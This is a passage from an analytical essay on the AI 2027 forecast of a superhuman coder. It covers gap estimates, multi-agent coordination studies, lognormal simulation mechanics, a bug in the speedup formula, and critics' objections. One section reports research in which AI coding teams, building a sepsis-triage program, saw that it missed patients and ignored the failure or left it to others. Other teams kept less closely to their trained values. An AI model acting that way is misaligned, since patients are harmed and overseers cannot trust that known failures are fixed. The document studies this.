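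Jurkovic's median for specialization is 0.4 months, or only about 12 days of progress. He thinks companies can already fine-tune models for their internal tasks without much difficulty, and that the main limit is the models' general ability. FutureSearch also expected general progress to help significantly. Lifland wrote only that this gap felt a little harder than the one for parallel projects.

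Fine-tuning works well for a company's programming conventions and internal tools, which change slowly and appear in thousands of old files. It is less useful for facts that change every week. If a team drops a project in July, a model fine-tuned in June won't have that information unless it can get it from colleagues or documents and retain it.

### An agent with three clients

Both small estimates depend on the assumption that the earlier milestones bring most of the skill. An invented example can test this. An agent can build any one of a company's pipelines (chains of programs that pass data along) and has to redesign how training runs record their results. The training team wants short records because writing them slows the run. The experiments team wants a full copy of the model saved every hour so it can restart from any point. The analysts want the result for every training example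 kept for a year. The company doesn't have enough storage for all three.

Each request is clear, and the agent is a good enough engineer to carry out any one of them and to discover that they conflict. But it can't learn from half a million lines of code that the experiments team will finish its project on Friday, or that the analysts would accept 1% of the examples if someone asked. An AI that can handle vague goals can find out what one client wants, but here it must also find out whose wishes matter most and who has the authority to decide.

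If the teams answer messages and a manager settles disputes, a competent new employee could probably sort this out in days, and the forecasters' premise looks right. If the company hasn't given the agent access to those conversations, the delay is adoption lag rather than a gap in ability. The premise is weakest when people discover mistakes only months later, for instance when an analyst looks for data that nobody kept. Projects with a single client give an AI little practice at avoiding such mistakes.

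Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues tested a simpler version of this problem in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026). They took real software tasks and added to each a second request that another developer might make. In the conflicting cases, a single program could satisfy both requests, but combining separate correct solutions to them failed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 62% of the time when it received both requests. When two agents worked simultaneously on one request each, unaware of each other, their combined code succeeded 16% of the time.

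Programming ability doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers let the agents check their work against the tests, the single agent's success rate rose to 98%, but the pair's rose only to 38%. Letting the pair exchange messages barely helped, raising its original rate to 20%. The agents usually discussed the right piece of code, and 59% of their conversations about conflicting requests reached a concrete agreement. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit.

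Working in turn helped much more. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, 54% of attempts succeeded. When the agents worked simultaneously but could exchange messages and knew each other's full request, 56% did. In most of those conversations, the agents put one of them in charge of the disputed code, and those attempts succeeded about twice as often as the others.

These results support Lifland's premise if one agent hears from all three teams, since Claude Opus 4.8 could usually reconcile two requests once it had both. They are less encouraging for a company where each team has its own agent. The test was also easier than the three-team example in one important way, because a solution that satisfied everyone always existed, so no agent had to decide whose request to refuse. But Mediratta and colleagues chose cases that needed coordination, so their results don't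 show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work.

Earlier models had similar trouble. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both parts. The agents' messages to each other were often vague, late or wrong, and the agents didn't always do what they had promised. The newer agents in Mediratta and colleagues' study stayed on topic better, which suggests some progress, but the two sets of tasks are too different to show how fast agents are improving.

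### FutureSearch's case for a large remainder

At a large AI company, a superhuman coder (SC) would mean thousands of copies working at once. The cost-and-speed milestone includes these copies, but the forecasters estimated that gap from prices and running speeds, which don't show whether the copies can work together. The "other" gap therefore has to include any extra time needed for learning to do so.

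Schwarz says FutureSearch's top candidate for an unforeseen difficulty is communication among agents. People would still choose the direction of research, but even with a narrow instruction, such as making one GPU kernel faster, a team of agents would have to decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results.

FutureSearch also mentions memory in its notes in the forecast. An AI would need to keep track of dozens of people's aims, which are often unstated and keep changing. It would also need to understand the organization's overall objectives, which shift with new business opportunities, new technology and social norms. Social norms seem to have little to do with most coding for AI research, but the rest realistically describes the three-team problem on a larger scale.

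However, the notes are weak support for a separate allowance of 14.7 months. FutureSearch's reasoning for the "other" gap is word for word the same as its reasoning for feedback loops, which it had already given 18.3 months. Because the milestones are ordered, the remainder should include only what an AI still can't do after it has learned to work from vague goals. If memory and unstated aims already account for part of the 18.3 months, FutureSearch may have counted them twice. Communication among agents is a better argument for a large remainder because it isn't in those notes. Lifland and Jurkovic give no reasons for their smaller estimates.

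### How teams of agents perform

METR's time-horizon trend can't settle this disagreement, because its tasks are self-contained and none requires an AI to go back and forth with a person. An AI could therefore reach a very long horizon on them without working with a colleague. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job independently. METR says that its data don't show which interpretation is right.

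*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

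With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agents' programs. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data. When they saw that it was missing patients, they were less likely to try to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. Across five models, these differences in behavior accounted statistically for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The explanation worked less well for a second task, a news recommender, where Mythos Preview's teams were only 3 points behind. More capable models did not consistently have smaller gaps.

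A company's coding agents could fail in the same way, with every part passing its own checks and nobody testing the whole. But the experiment measured which of two incompatible goals the agents favored, not how well they could program, so it is little help in estimating how many months to add to a forecast. In an earlier study of 12 tasks, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) even found that teams achieved business goals better than single agents, although the teams kept less closely to the values their developers had trained into them.

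The problem in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams was also fairly easy to fix. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and having the manager write a safety specification usually brought teams close to the single agents' level. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The successful fix needed only different instructions, which suggests that some coordination failures come from how people set up the team and would not take months of AI progress to overcome.

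Mathematics provides the most impressive examples of agents working together. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a project to rewrite the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days, about 86 times the total in the engineering-complexity milestone. The project also had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, so the work involved more than transcription.

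So neither the size of a project nor the number of agents makes success impossible. But theorems are unusually easy to divide among agents. One agent can use a statement that another has proved without knowing how the proof works, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. In ordinary software, a program can pass along a correctly formatted file that lacks the data the analysts needed. Axiom's agents also had a lot of human help. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 human contributors and includes the proof blueprint that the agents were given at the start.

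With exact goals and automatic checking, agents may need much less direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The team was one sixth the number of copies that an SC would provide to a company with 200 engineers. But the agents began with 60 exact statements to prove and 47 results from an earlier version of the proof. Early attempts at that version failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which.

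Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives an explanation that fits both the successes and the failures. Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but they have trouble working as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A company could reduce this problem by putting one agent in charge of each project and specifying exactly what the projects exchange. Someone would still have to work out specifications that serve all three teams, whereas in the mathematical projects people supplied the goals in advance.

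### A number for the unknown

Schwarz identified communication among agents as a difficulty, but there may be others that none of the forecasters thought of. The model allows for these with one more lognormal distribution. An intuitive estimate of this gap is better than none, because omitting it would assume that the list of difficulties was complete.

The estimates for the unknown remainder are fairly small compared with those for the named gaps. Lifland's medians for the other six gaps add up to 37 months, so his 5.5 months for the remainder adds about 15%. Jurkovic's estimate adds 10% and FutureSearch's adds 25%. A builder may add a similar contingency to a budget but can base it on past overruns, whereas the forecasters had no comparable record of what earlier lists of AI gaps had missed.

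The lognormal also has consequences that a forecaster may not intend. If *a* and *b* are the ends of the 80% interval and *m* is the median, the spread σ and the mean are

$$\sigma=\frac{\ln(b/a)}{2.563}, \qquad \text{mean}=m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

Lifland's interval of 1 to 30 months gives a median of 5.5 months but a mean of about 13, because a small chance of very long delays raises the average. It also implies about a 4% chance that unforeseen difficulties will take more than five years to overcome at the 2024 rate of progress, and a 1% chance that they will take more than ten. These probabilities come from the shape of the curve, not from evidence about rare obstacles. FutureSearch's interval implies a median of 10.8 months instead of the stated 14.7. Its estimate for feedback loops has the same kind of mismatch.

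The "other" gap can't represent a surprise that speeds up progress, such as a training method that closes several gaps together, because a lognormal is always positive. It also covers only missing abilities. Schwarz warns that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor, and all the forecasters put their overall median one or two years later than the model's.

New evidence about the "other" gap is hard to use because the gap's milestone is the SC itself, so nobody can observe that it has closed until the forecast event has happened. A forecaster can still measure part of the gap by giving each newly discovered difficulty its own milestone. After the 2026 studies, one such milestone could be "same as above, but with a different agent receiving each team's requests". The "other" gap should then shrink by however much time the forecaster had already allowed for coordination.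 The total would increase only if coordination turned out to need more time than that.

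## From separate gaps to a range of dates

The medians for all seven gaps add up to 42.5 months for Lifland, 32.6 for Jurkovic and 74.6 for FutureSearch. A forecaster can't simply add these totals to the saturation date, because they are in 2024-months and because adding medians usually doesn't give the median of the total. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore used a simulation. Each run draws a value for every uncertain quantity and calculates when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. Thousands of runs give a distribution of dates.

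### One run of the simulation

A run has six steps.

1. Draw a date for the saturation of RE-Bench.
2. Draw a size for each of the seven gaps. The draws are correlated, so a run with one large gap tends to have others.
3. Add the sizes to get the total distance to an SC in 2024-months.
4. Cover that distance one day at a time, at a speed that rises as AI helps more with research.
5. From about 2028 or 2029, reduce the speed to allow for slower growth in research staff and computing power.
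6. Subtract the lead that a company's internal models have over its public ones.

The last step is needed because the forecasters based their estimates on public models, while the SC only has to exist inside a company. They estimated that companies' internal models are 0.25 to 6 months ahead of public ones, which implies a median of 1.2 months.

With Lifland's medians, saturation comes around the end of 2026, and the 42.5 months of progress take about 22 calendar months. Subtracting the internal lead puts the SC around September 2028. The full simulation gave a median of December 2028, so this single run shows fairly well how the model reaches its central date, though it is a poor guide to the range.

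### Why medians mislead

The 80% interval determines a lognormal's mean as well as its median, and when the interval is wide, the mean is much higher than the median, as it was for Lifland's "other" gap. The table shows this for six of Lifland's gaps, in 2024-months. It leaves out the time-horizon gap, which isn't lognormal because the simulation calculates it from other inputs.

| Gap | 80% interval | Median | Mean |
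|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering complexity | 0.5 to 18 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Feedback loops | 0.8 to 45 | 6.0 | 20.7 |
| Parallel projects | 0.5 to 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Specialization | 0.5 to 6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Cost and speed | 1 to 48 | 6.9 | 21.7 |
| Other | 1 to 30 | 5.5 | 13.2 |
| Sum | | 24.5 | 68 |

The cost-and-speed gap can be at most 6.9 months shorter than its median, but it has a one in ten chance of being at least 41 months longer. A short gap elsewhere can't offset that much extra time, so the total of several such gaps is more likely to be above the sum of their medians than below it.

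Titotal mentions this effect in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which otherwise mostly uses medians. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* also concedes in a footnote that adding medians is probably not valid.

The mismatch between FutureSearch's stated medians and its intervals also affects its total. The stated medians for the same six gaps add up to 61.9 months, but the medians implied by the intervals add up to only 46, so the distance to an SC in its simulation was probably considerably shorter than 74.6 months.

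### What correlation does to the total

To correlate the gap sizes, the simulation draws a number for each gap from a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.7 between each pair of numbers. It converts each number to a percentile and uses the gap size at that percentile. If the feedback-loops gap is at its 90th percentile, 45 months, the median cost-and-speed gap is 27 months, compared with 6.9 months without the correlation.

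Correlation among Lifland's six gaps leaves the mean of their total at about 68 months (in 2024-months) but changes the rest of the distribution.

| Correlation | Median total | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 43 | 17 to 130 |
| 0.7 (as in the simulation) | 30 | 6 to 150 |
| 1 (all move together) | 24.5 | 4 to 151 |

If all six gaps moved together, adding the ends of their intervals would give the interval for the total, which is the 4 to 151 months in the last row. This is also the only case in which the medians add up to the median of the total.

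Correlation between the gaps mostly changes the lower end of the range. If the six gaps are independent, the chance that all of them are below their medians is 1 in 64, so nearly every run includes at least one gap at or above its median. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 1 in 2. The upper end changes less because one long gap can push the total past 100 months by itself.

A forecaster who believes that the difficulties are closely related should therefore expect an earlier median date, as long as the estimates for the individual gaps stay the same. Related difficulties are more likely to be all easy or all hard, and a very early SC requires every gap to be short.

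Lifland and Jurkovic explain why the correlation should be positive but not why it should be 0.7. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.7 shortens the median total by about 13 months. If the time-horizon gap is treated in the same way, the median for all seven gaps is a little over 50 months, not 42.5.

### From 2024-months to calendar months

The simulation next has to decide how fast AI companies will cover the distance. It uses a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI software research goes with AI assistance than without it. The forecasters assumed that better algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and growth in computing power for the other half. AI assistance speeds up only the first half, so if *m* is the multiplier, the overall speed compared with 2024 is

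$$v = \frac{m + 1}{2}$$

Lifland's median multiplier for an SC was 8.5, which would therefore make overall AI progress 4.75 times as fast. His 80% interval was 2.5 to 40. Jurkovic's median was 5.5, with an 80% interval of 2 to 20. They expected algorithmic progress at saturation to be only 5% to 60% faster than in 2024.

Between saturation and the SC, the multiplier rises from a starting value $m_0$ to a final value $m_1$. If *x* is the fraction of the total distance that AI has covered, the forecasters meant to use

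$$m(x) = 1 + (m_0 - 1)\left(\frac{m_1 - 1}{m_0 - 1}\right)^{x}$$

In this formula, the part of the multiplier above 1 grows exponentially. Going from 10% faster to 20% faster takes as much progress as going from 100% faster to 200% faster. But the code left out the subtraction and the addition of 1, and so calculated

$$m(x) = m_0\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)^{x}$$

Both formulas have the same starting and final values, but the second rises much earlier. The table shows the multiplier as it rises from 1.1 to 8.5.

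| Fraction of the distance covered | As intended | As coded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1/4 | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 1/2 | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| 3/4 | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

To find the calendar time *T* for a total distance *G*, divide each small piece of the distance by the speed at that point and add up the results:

$$T = \int_0^1 \frac{G}{\big(m(x)+1\big)/2}\,dx$$

For Lifland's 42.5 months of progress, with computing power growing at its 2024 rate throughout, the intended formula gives

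$$T = 42.5\left(1 - \frac{\ln(9.5/2.1)}{\ln(7.5/0.1)}\right) \approx 28 \text{ months}$$

and the formula in the code gives

$$T = 2 \times 42.5\left(1 - \frac{\ln(9.5/2.1)}{\ln(8.5/1.1)}\right) \approx 22 \text{ months}$$

As intended, AI assistance saves about a third of the time. The saving is modest for a final multiplier of 8.5 because the multiplier stays low for most of the distance and the growth of computing power doesn't speed up.

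### The slowdown after 2028

In runs where SC takes longer to arrive, two assumptions delay it further. The forecasters assumed that computing power would grow half as fast from 2029, and that the number of human researchers would grow more slowly if there was no SC by about 2028.

It was not obvious how to combine fewer researchers with AI assistance, so the simulation uses the geometric mean of two estimates. If AI multiplies what each person can do, halving the human contribution halves the total, from *m* to *m*/2. If AI's output simply adds to people's, only half of the original human contribution disappears, which leaves *m* − 1/2. With a multiplier of 3, the estimates are 1.5 and 2.5, and their geometric mean is 1.94. Since the contribution of computing power has also fallen from 1 to 0.5, the overall speed is about 1.2 instead of 2.

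The slowdown makes the final date more sensitive to AI assistance. Suppose saturation comes at the end of 2026, both slowdowns begin in January 2029, and AI assistance never speeds up research. The first 24 months of progress take 24 calendar months, but the remaining 18.5 take 37, for a total of 61. With the speedups in the code, the same 42.5 months of progress took 22 calendar months, so the speedups bring the SC forward by more than three years. This fits titotal's finding that removing the speedups from Lifland's simulation moved the median four years later.

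### How a backcast exposed the error

Titotal found the problem with the speedup formula by running it backwards. A *backcast* applies a forecasting model to the past to check its results against what happened. Using Jurkovic's median inputs, titotal ran the multiplier back from about 1.1 in early 2025 to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down in 2022. The backcast also implied that progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

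Titotal concluded that the formula was unjustified. It gives a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if the final multiplier for an SC is 1.17, which is hardly any speedup. The forecasters replied that the code did not match what they had intended. The coded formula approaches 0 as you go back in time, while the intended one approaches 1, as it should if earlier researchers had little or no help from AI.

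In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note to their write-up that described the bug and estimated that it had shifted the median SC date by about nine months, more than the five or six months in the worked example. Part of the difference probably comes from the slowdown, which further delays any run that the correction pushes past 2028.

Even the corrected formula is a guess about how AI assistance will grow. It implies that AI progress as a whole won't be twice as fast as in 2024 until about 70% of the distance has been covered. In November 2026, METR found that AI might already be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. If so, either much of the distance has already been covered or speedups are arriving earlier than the formula predicts. But the finding is tentative and concerns a single company. The forecasters have become less optimistic about these speedups, which is a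 large part of why their replacement model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicts full coding automation about three to five years later.

### The bet against Amdahl's law

A different objection concerns whether such multipliers are possible at all. Amdahl's law is a rule from computing about the benefit of speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction *p* of the work runs *s* times as fast, the speedup for the whole job is

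$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI did half of all research work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would go only twice as fast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that AI development includes many activities besides designing and running experiments, such as cleaning data, building evaluations and managing training runs, and that the ones that are harder to automate will limit the overall speedup. The post mainly criticizes the *AI 2027* forecast for what happens after the SC, which has multipliers as high as 2,000, but the reasoning also applies to a multiplier of 8.5.

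To show how much the forecast depends on AI assistance, the post's author estimated how long the work would take without it. The author added up each forecaster's median gaps and called the resulting 30 to 75 months "human-only, software-only" time. In the comments, Lifland at first thought the author had confused this with the calendar time from the present to an SC, because the numbers were so close to the forecast's final results. After the author explained where the numbers came from, Lifland agreed that they left out the effect of future AI assistance. But he pointed out that they were not "software-only", because they were based on computing power continuing to grow as it had recently. The author corrected the post.

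A reader who thought the figures covered software alone might shorten them to allow for growing computing power, which would count that growth twice. "Human-only" isn't quite accurate either, because researchers in 2024 were already using AI tools.

*Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* later withdrew the main objection, after other commenters explained that an AI reaches each milestone only when its weakest necessary skill is good enough. An SC must be able to do all the research engineering, including the tasks that are hardest to automate, so a difficult engineering task would delay the SC rather than remain a bottleneck once it exists. The author still doubted that AI would improve quickly at messy tasks, and that such large speedups were possible with limited computing power, data and human expertise.

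This reply works for the SC but not for earlier AI systems, which by definition still can't do some of the work. Under Amdahl's law, a multiplier of 1.87 halfway to the SC requires AI to eliminate at least 47% of research time. The code's multiplier of 3.06 requires at least 67%, which is much harder to believe at that stage.

The forecasters respond that research also goes faster if AI chooses better experiments, even when each one takes as long to run as before. This is an exception to the simple formula, but according to the post, choosing experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late. The intended formula fits this objection better than the coded one because it keeps the multiplier low for most of the distance.

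### The resulting dates

The forecasters published two sets of dates: those produced by the simulation, and an overall forecast that also allowed for factors outside the simulation. The table gives the medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | January 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
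| Overall | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | November 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz attributes FutureSearch's later date to four gaps: engineering complexity, feedback loops, cost and speed, and unforeseen difficulties. FutureSearch added 39 more months of progress for these gaps than the other two forecasters did on average. Its expectation that AI would master long tasks sooner offset only about 4 of those months. The overall forecast is later than the simulation's mainly because governments might intervene, a company might stumble, or companies might not make a superhuman coder their top priority.

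Jurkovic's overall forecast has a later median than his simulation but an earlier upper end, 2040 instead of 2044. He apparently thought the simulation gave too much weight to both very early and very late dates.

Lifland's and FutureSearch's medians are later than 2027, yet 2027 was one of the most likely single years in all three simulations. This is normal for a distribution with a long upper tail. For Lifland's six lognormal gaps, the median total is about 30 months, but the single most likely total is around 6 months. The early dates fall within a few years, while the later ones spread over decades, so no late year is very likely by itself.

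This helps explain why *AI 2027* puts the SC in a year that most of its forecasters considered early. A comment in *Comments on AI 2027* says that all the scenario's authors considered roughly 2027 the most likely year for an SC and gave at least about a 20% chance of one by then. The year 2027 was also Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and they kept it after his median moved to early 2028.

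The most likely year is a poor way to compare versions of the model. Titotal points out that Lifland's distribution peaks in the same place with and without AI speedups, even though the medians are four years apart. The peak consists of runs in which nearly everything goes quickly, so AI speedups save little time in them.

### The revision of May 2025

A month after publication, Lifland revised his simulation in response to criticism from Peter Johnson, who suggested or inspired all the changes. The median for the benchmarks-and-gaps model moved from December 2028 to March 2030, and the new 80% interval ran from February 2026 to 2095. The years 2027 and 2028 were now about equally likely to be when the SC arrived, and slightly more likely than any other year. The table shows how each change affected the median.

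| Change | Months later (+) or earlier (−) |
|---|---|
| Modeling diminishing returns to research | +8 |
| New forecast for growth in research staff | +4 |
| New forecast for growth in computing power | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how much progress comes from software | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doublings of the time horizon speed up | +1 |
| Chance of accelerating growth now depends on the time horizon | −1 |
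| Software's initial share of progress raised from 50% to 55% | −3 |

These effects add up to 13 of the 15 months. Lifland estimated each one from 5,000 simulation runs and warned that differences of a month or two were not reliable.

The largest change was to how faster research affects algorithmic progress. In the original model, if AI made research three times as fast, algorithms would improve three times as fast for as long as the speedup lasted. In the revision, each doubling of the total research effort to date produces the same amount of progress. If researchers have put in 100 units of effort, the next step takes another 100, the one after that 200 and the third 400. Easy discoveries come first, so AI assistance has to keep growing to maintain the same rate of progress. The revised model also calculates research effort from labor and computing power together instead of applying a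 multiplier directly.

Raising software's share had the opposite effect because software is the part that AI can speed up. The change to how time horizons accelerate had little effect, though it delayed the forecast from the simpler time-horizon extension model by five months, because that model starts from a shorter horizon, where Lifland now considered acceleration less likely.

Titotal noticed that the revision's more complicated equations still contained the original speedup formula. The March 2030 median therefore does not include the correction that Lifland and Jurkovic described in December, which would have moved the median later. In a reply below *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, Lifland wrote that his two revised models still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of an SC by the end of 2027.

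It is hard to tell whether the revision made the distribution much wider, because the original write-up gave the upper end only as "after 2050". The revised upper end of 2095 may be mostly a more exact statement of the same result.

### Which inputs make the range so wide

A simple test is to raise one of Lifland's inputs at a time from its median to its 90th percentile, leaving the others unchanged.

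| Input | Increase |
|---|---|
| Time-horizon gap | 126 months of progress |
| Cost-and-speed gap | 41 months of progress |
| Feedback-loops gap | 39 months of progress |
| "Other" gap | 25 months of progress |
| Engineering-complexity gap | 15 months of progress |
| Specialization gap | 4 months of progress |
| Parallel-projects gap | 3 months of progress |
| Saturation date | About 4 calendar years |

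The time-horizon gap has by far the largest effect because its doubling time is so uncertain. The saturation date also matters a lot. Jurkovic's confidence in early saturation is one reason his upper end was 2044 while the others' went past 2050.

The final progress multiplier has a surprisingly small effect, given how much people argued about it. With the intended formula and 42.5 months to cover, a multiplier of 2.5 gives 34 calendar months and a multiplier of 40 gives 21. These are the ends of the 80% interval, and they differ by only 13 months because even a very high final multiplier applies in full only at the end. How early the multiplier starts to rise can matter as much as how high it goes. The internal lead has an even smaller effect and can hardly shift the date by more than half a year.

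Because the gaps are correlated, several long ones are more likely to occur in the same run, and the slowdown lengthens them further. At half the 2024 speed, an extra 39 months for feedback loops would become six and a half years.

New evidence could considerably narrow the range for the time-horizon gap, the largest of these inputs. If the doubling time stayed near four months on much longer tasks, forecasters could rule out most of that range's upper tail. The feedback-loops and "other" gaps, for which they have no such trend to follow, would then account for more of the remaining uncertainty in the dates.

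## Objections to the method as a whole, and the replies

A benchmarks-and-gaps forecast assumes that forecasters can list the important gaps in advance, that they can estimate how many months of progress each will take to close, and that the sum of those estimates is more accurate than a single overall judgment. Critics have objected to all three assumptions, and to using the resulting dates to make decisions.

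### Whether the list can be complete

According to the post *Comments on AI 2027*, lists of missing abilities have a poor record in AI forecasting. People have unreliable intuitions about what a task requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones.

Chess is the usual example. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellectual effort. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, but it could do little besides play chess.

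Lifland replied that with most earlier benchmarks it was clearer that solving them would fall far short of a superhuman coder (SC), though he accepted chess as a warning. Chess is a problem for this reply, because the distance between chess and general intelligence became obvious only after computers had mastered the game. A better defense is that "intelligence" was so vague that people could keep adding requirements, whereas the SC has a fixed definition, which new gaps can't change even if they delay its arrival.

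The length of the delay depends on how many surprises there are. Suppose that closing one set of gaps always reveals another set that takes a fraction *f* as long. If the original list takes *G* months, the total is

$$G\,(1 + f + f^2 + \dots) = \frac{G}{1-f}$$

Lifland's named gaps add up to 37 months, and his 5.5 months for unforeseen difficulties correspond to an *f* of about 0.13. FutureSearch's larger allowance corresponds to an *f* of about 0.2. The objection is therefore that these fractions are too small. If each set of gaps revealed another half as large, Lifland's total would be 74 months instead of 42.5.

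Forecasters can also expect obstacles that turn out to be minor. After computers beat the best chess players, many people thought that Go required a kind of intuition computers lacked. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that beating the best Go players might take another ten years, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best, in 2016. Most of Kirgis's colleagues expected AI agents to get stuck on engineering errors during their research projects, but the agents did not.

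The same post criticizes the list for leaving out the ability to come up with new ideas. Lifland answered that an SC doesn't particularly need it and that AI already has some of it. His answer is fair for the SC, whose definition leaves ideas to people, but not for forecasts of what happens after the SC arrives.

The post's deeper objection concerns skills that no benchmark can capture. It takes the term *legibility* from the political scientist James C. Scott, who used it for the way institutions simplify things to make them measurable, often losing local, practical knowledge. AI companies train for what they can measure, so skills that depend on context may improve more slowly than benchmark scores. A likely example is an engineer's sense of which colleague's request can wait. This would make some gaps larger than expected and harder to notice.

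### Guessing the size of a gap

Titotal, a physicist who has never worked at an AI company, mostly declined to judge the individual gaps, but objected generally that the estimates are guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody has a good way to validate them. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that this part of the model is mostly guessing. He would probably remove the later steps from the calculation and use them only to inform his intuition.

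One answer is that the milestones are concrete. An evaluator could, in principle, give an AI a huge codebase and a vague request and see whether it succeeds. But this would only show whether AI has reached the milestone. The forecaster can check the estimate of the time needed only when the gap closes, and then learns about only one of the seven gaps.

A correct estimate may be only weak evidence for the method if its range was wide. Lifland's interval for long tasks runs from 2 to 144 months of progress, so almost any outcome would fall inside it. If his intervals are well calibrated, five or six of the seven gaps should fall within their ranges, but a forecaster can also achieve this by making every range very wide.

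A better test is to look up how long AI took to get from passing automatic tests to satisfying human reviewers on similar tasks, and compare new guesses with that. Jurkovic's comparison of messy and tidy tasks was a small step towards this. This test works for abilities that AI already has on short tasks, but there are no earlier cases of AI running several interacting month-long projects.

The forecasters also answer that every available method relies on judgment. Even leaving a gap out of the forecast amounts to estimating that it adds no time. Lifland told titotal that he would like more empirical support but could not get it without leaving out highly relevant factors.

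Even the simpler time-horizon extension model has this problem, because someone must decide what horizon an SC needs. Lifland chose 10 years and Jurkovic 1.5 months. The difference is more than six doublings, which take about 28 months at the 4.5 months per doubling that both assumed. This model puts the judgment into a single number, which makes it harder to see what the number includes.

*Comments on AI 2027* also argues that small errors in estimating the gaps could have large consequences. Its author expected AI companies to run out of investors' money unless they became profitable. An SC that needed only the progress possible by 2027 might therefore arrive on time, but one that needed another year of progress at the same rate might not arrive until the mid-2030s.

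Lifland doubted that the drop would be so steep, because an AI close to an SC would bring in revenue and attract investment. But he called the model's assumptions about slower growth after 2028 quick guesses. We don't yet know whether the critic's prediction is right. If it is, an estimate in months of progress is a poor guide to calendar dates even when it is nearly correct.

### Adding estimates or judging the whole

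The statistical case for splitting up a forecast is that errors partly cancel. A forecaster who overestimates one gap may underestimate another. Suppose there are *n* equal gaps, the typical error is the same for each, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. As a percentage, the error in the total is then smaller than the error in a single gap by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If the errors in the seven gap estimates are independent, adding the estimates removes 62% of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, which the simulation uses for the gap sizes, adding them removes only 14%. Errors can be correlated because someone who generally underestimates how hard AI research is will underestimate all seven gaps. If the errors are as correlated as the forecasters assume the gap sizes are, canceling errors are a weak reason to prefer the sum to an overall judgment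 of similar quality.

Experiments on human judgment give the method qualified support. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting a problem into parts improved people's estimates of extreme and very uncertain quantities but often worsened their estimates of others. The date of an SC is uncertain, but the participants estimated quantities with known answers, and they multiplied the parts, whereas this method adds them.

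In *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, Kruger and Evans (2004) asked people to list the steps of everyday tasks before estimating how long they would take. This made the estimates longer and reduced the usual tendency to underestimate. Listing the gaps may have lengthened Lifland's forecast in the same way, since Lifland's median was December 2028 with the list of gaps and August 2027 with the simpler model. But the models also differ in other ways, and people know the steps of everyday tasks far better than anyone knows the steps to an SC.

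### Free parameters and prior beliefs

A model with many adjustable inputs can produce almost any date, and titotal argued that a complicated model makes it easy to build in the answer you want unnoticed. Titotal counted nine parameters in the time-horizon extension model and about five more in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, compared with 11 measured time horizons.

To show how little the data constrain the forecast, titotal drew six curves that were all defensible fits to METR's results, and noted when each would reach the horizons Jurkovic and Lifland required for an SC.

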